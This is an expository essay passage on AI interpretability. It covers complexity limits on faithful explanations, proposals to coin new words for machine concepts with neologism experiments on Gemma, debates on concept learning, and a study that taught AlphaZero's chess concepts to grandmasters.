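For a yes/no classifier, the inequality places almost no limit on the explanation of a single decision, because the correct output is only one bit. "Refuse, with probability 0.9" is completely faithful by this definition, although it gives an applicant no reason for the decision. To get a limit on explaining the whole classifier, one can treat a batch of cases as a single input and the list of their labels as the output. If the labels of 10,000 applicants have a complexity of 6,000 bits, and the classifier's total for the first term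 is 4,000, then a complete explanation of the classifier needs about 2,000 bits. That is only 250 characters, so this limit is weak too.

How restrictive the result is therefore depends on the complexity of the task, which nobody can compute for realistic tasks. Suzuki and Wang admit this, and hypothesize that no short program can do what large language models do. They point out that computers generated text poorly before such models existed.

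They conclude that researchers should stop trying to provide completely faithful explanations and that regulators should plan for incomplete ones. The advice is reasonable, but the theorem covers only complete faithfulness, and they leave partial faithfulness to future work. The difference between the two can be large. In the example of the bank with ten exceptional cells, one line describes the classifier with 99% accuracy. The theorem also does not address what an explanation may leave out, which depends on the reader's purpose and on whether she knows about the omission.

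### New words for machine concepts

The length of a description depends on the available words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) therefore propose coining new ones in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that human and machine concepts differ, even where they seem to match. For example, researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's version its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered. They also argue that words stay in use only if they are general enough to be useful often and specific enough to be informative, which is roughly what an explanation needs.

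People can combine existing words to describe a distinction that has no word of its own. English speakers, for example, say "light blue" and "dark blue", where Russian has a separate basic word for each. Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing words, but they argue for new words because such descriptions may be long and awkward to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, which would slow conversation, and they couldn't form words such as "houseboat" or "courthouse".

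A new word has to be explained when it is introduced, so it shortens the writing only if the concept comes up again. If the explanation takes 200 words and an analyst needs the concept in 50 reports, explaining it each time would take 10,000 words, while defining a word for it once and using that word in each report would take 250. This suggests coining words for features that come up repeatedly and describing the others when needed.

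*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) sets out an old philosophical argument that learning can provide only abbreviations. According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, people learn a concept by forming hypotheses about it and testing them. To form the right hypothesis, they must already be able to express the concept in terms they have. Learning therefore can't let them express anything they couldn't express before, just as no program written in Python can make Python able to express more than it already could.

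Some critics reply that people do learn basic concepts that aren't combinations of old ones. The psychologist Susan Carey argues that children do this with numbers, when they connect the list of counting words with small sets of objects. Georges Rey answers that this increases what children can express in practice, but not what they could express in principle.

Rule and Piantadosi accept much of Fodor's point about expressive power but think it matters less than he supposed. They argue that people probably already have all the expressive power they could have in theory, but that limited memory and time keep them from using most of it. Combining old concepts into new ones can therefore change what people are able to think. They also reject the idea that a person either has a concept or doesn't. If they are right, a distinction that a classifier has learned could be a combination of familiar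 concepts and still be new to people in every way that matters for an explanation.

### Teaching a word to a language model

Hewitt and colleagues tested their proposal by adding new words to the language model Gemma. They put a new word into requests and trained only that word's embedding, using pairs of better and worse answers. The rest of the model stayed the same, so the model behaved exactly as before on requests without the word.

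One word meant "make sure the answer has the requested length". On the held-out requests, which asked for long answers of a specified length, the original model never met the requirement, but with the new word it met it much more often. Another word meant "varied". The researchers asked Gemma for a whole number from 1 to 9 and counted the attempts it took to hit a target. Random guessing succeeds within ten attempts 69% of the time. Gemma guessed 5 or 7 so often that it had only about a 20% chance of success after 100 attempts, and the new word greatly improved that chance.

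Both words were used to teach a human concept to a machine, whereas an explanation has to teach a machine's concept to people. The only experiment in that direction created a word for what Gemma rates as a good answer. The researchers had Gemma score several of its own answers to each request, then trained the word on the highest and lowest. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. In the researchers' example, the good answer was effusive and the bad one was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. This reveals something about Gemma's standards, but the difference in scores is small, and nobody tested whether people had learned to apply the word.

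In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) went on to ask whether a model can translate such words back into English. They taught Gemma a word for each of seven kinds of answer, then asked it for synonyms and questioned it about what each word meant. Another model condensed its replies to the questions into one long description of each word. To test the translations, the researchers put them into requests in place of the new words. The table shows how far each version moved the model from its usual answers toward the kind in the training examples. A figure above 100% means the model's answers went further than the examples.

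| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a long description did nearly as well as the new word, and a single existing word did much worse. This fits the view that most such concepts can be described, though not briefly. But it is weak evidence about concepts that have no English name, because the researchers created the training examples by asking a language model in plain English for short answers, flattering answers and so on. A short description therefore existed in every case. The translation failed for the word that produced "like", even though "use the word 'like' often"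 would have been accurate.

In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the new word that meant "one sentence". When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, also gave much shorter answers, with the median falling from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because both models treat it as meaning "brief" but people do not. A short English description of a feature can therefore work for the model and still mislead a human reader.

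They also trained three words together, for answers that were short, contained more numbers, or were more probable according to a Gemini model than Gemma's usual answer. The last concept is easy to define, but a person couldn't apply it just by reading the answers. The new word for it produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers gave Gemma five examples. When all three concepts were requested at once, a combined success score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples. For short answers with more numbers, the examples did slightly better. The training data included requests that combined the words, so this experiment doesn't test combinations absent from the training data.

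### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess provides a more direct test of whether people can learn a distinction from a machine. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

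They first looked for positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They then searched for a direction v in the network's internal activity that satisfied

v · (activity in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activity in the worse line)

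at every step, while using as few units as possible. For plans that worked by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. As with sparse autoencoders, the method assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, so it could miss concepts with more complicated shapes.

Many of these directions represented ideas that players already knew, or applied to only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the student on some of those positions, tested it on others, and kept the concept only if the student could learn it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a comparison, improved much less.

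The next filter tested for novelty. They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and compared how well the internal activity from each set could reconstruct each concept's direction. They kept a concept only if the activity from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates remained.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried further positions. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept its advantage. All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching, and their comments suggested that they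 understood the plans behind them.

With so few players, practice or easier positions could account for part of a before-and-after gain. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero's moves, and a player might find the same move for a different reason. The result is further limited to concepts that another network had already learned, because the researchers filtered out the rest. People can probably learn some of a machine's unfamiliar distinctions, but the study doesn't show what proportion.

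Online workers found existing words for what the network had detected in the mug shots, but Schut and colleagues deliberately avoided the need for new language. They gave the grandmasters no verbal definitions and relied on their ability to generalise from examples. People can therefore use a distinction that has no name. A name might make the distinction easier to discuss, but a person could know the name and still be unable to find the move.

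The researchers chose top players partly because such players might be able to grasp concepts slightly beyond current human knowledge. A beginner would probably learn little from the same positions, so whether people can learn a distinction depends on what they already know as well as on the machine.
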